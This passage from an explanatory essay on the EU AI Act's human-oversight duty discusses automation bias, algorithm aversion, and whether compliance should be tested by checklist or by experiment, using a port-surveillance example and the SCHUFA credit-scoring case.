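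Laux and Ruschemeier think that re-enacting a decision in an experiment would be too costly and slow for most legal cases. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what operators knew about automation bias and whether the timing of their decisions suggests lapses of attention. The log of opened readings is therefore valuable legal evidence, but an expert who saw only the log could still assume that an operator who opened every reading had paid attention to them.

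Before anything goes wrong, regulators face the same choice between paperwork and tests. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare the two in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* An auditor with a checklist could confirm that there is a stop button and that operators were warned about over-reliance. This is cheap, but all 30 officers in the example could have signed a form saying they were warned, and 12 would still have overlooked the tanker. An experiment measures whether oversight works, but it needs people trained in research methods, and its results may not apply elsewhere. It is also unclear how often to repeat the experiment, for example whether each software update or change of staff requires a new one.

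Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first, then an experiment if the checklist does not settle the matter. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, because a company can always justify its choices afterwards. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on automation bias. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies will want to impose the cost on every high-risk system.

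Testing looks more manageable if the provider funds it. A two-hour test of 60 officers would take 120 hours of staff time, which is a lot for one port to fund but little for a company that sells the same map to 50 ports. Each port could then run a smaller test to check whether its own workload and traffic change the result.

Complying with Article 14 would not settle every legal question about reliance. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's highest court considered whether a lender's decision depended decisively on an automated score, even though a person formally made it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision could count as automated even if the provider and deployer had met their duties under the AI Act. If a lender's staff almost never depart from the score,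 its decisions could count as automated even if they all know what automation bias is.

The awareness duty could also make people rely on the system too little. Article 14 names automation bias but not algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than a person's. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may therefore design systems that encourage people to override their advice, leaving deployers and the public to bear the consequences of the resulting errors. A regulator who tested only with wrong flags would give the best score to a port whose officers dismissed every red dot, even those that correctly marked smugglers.
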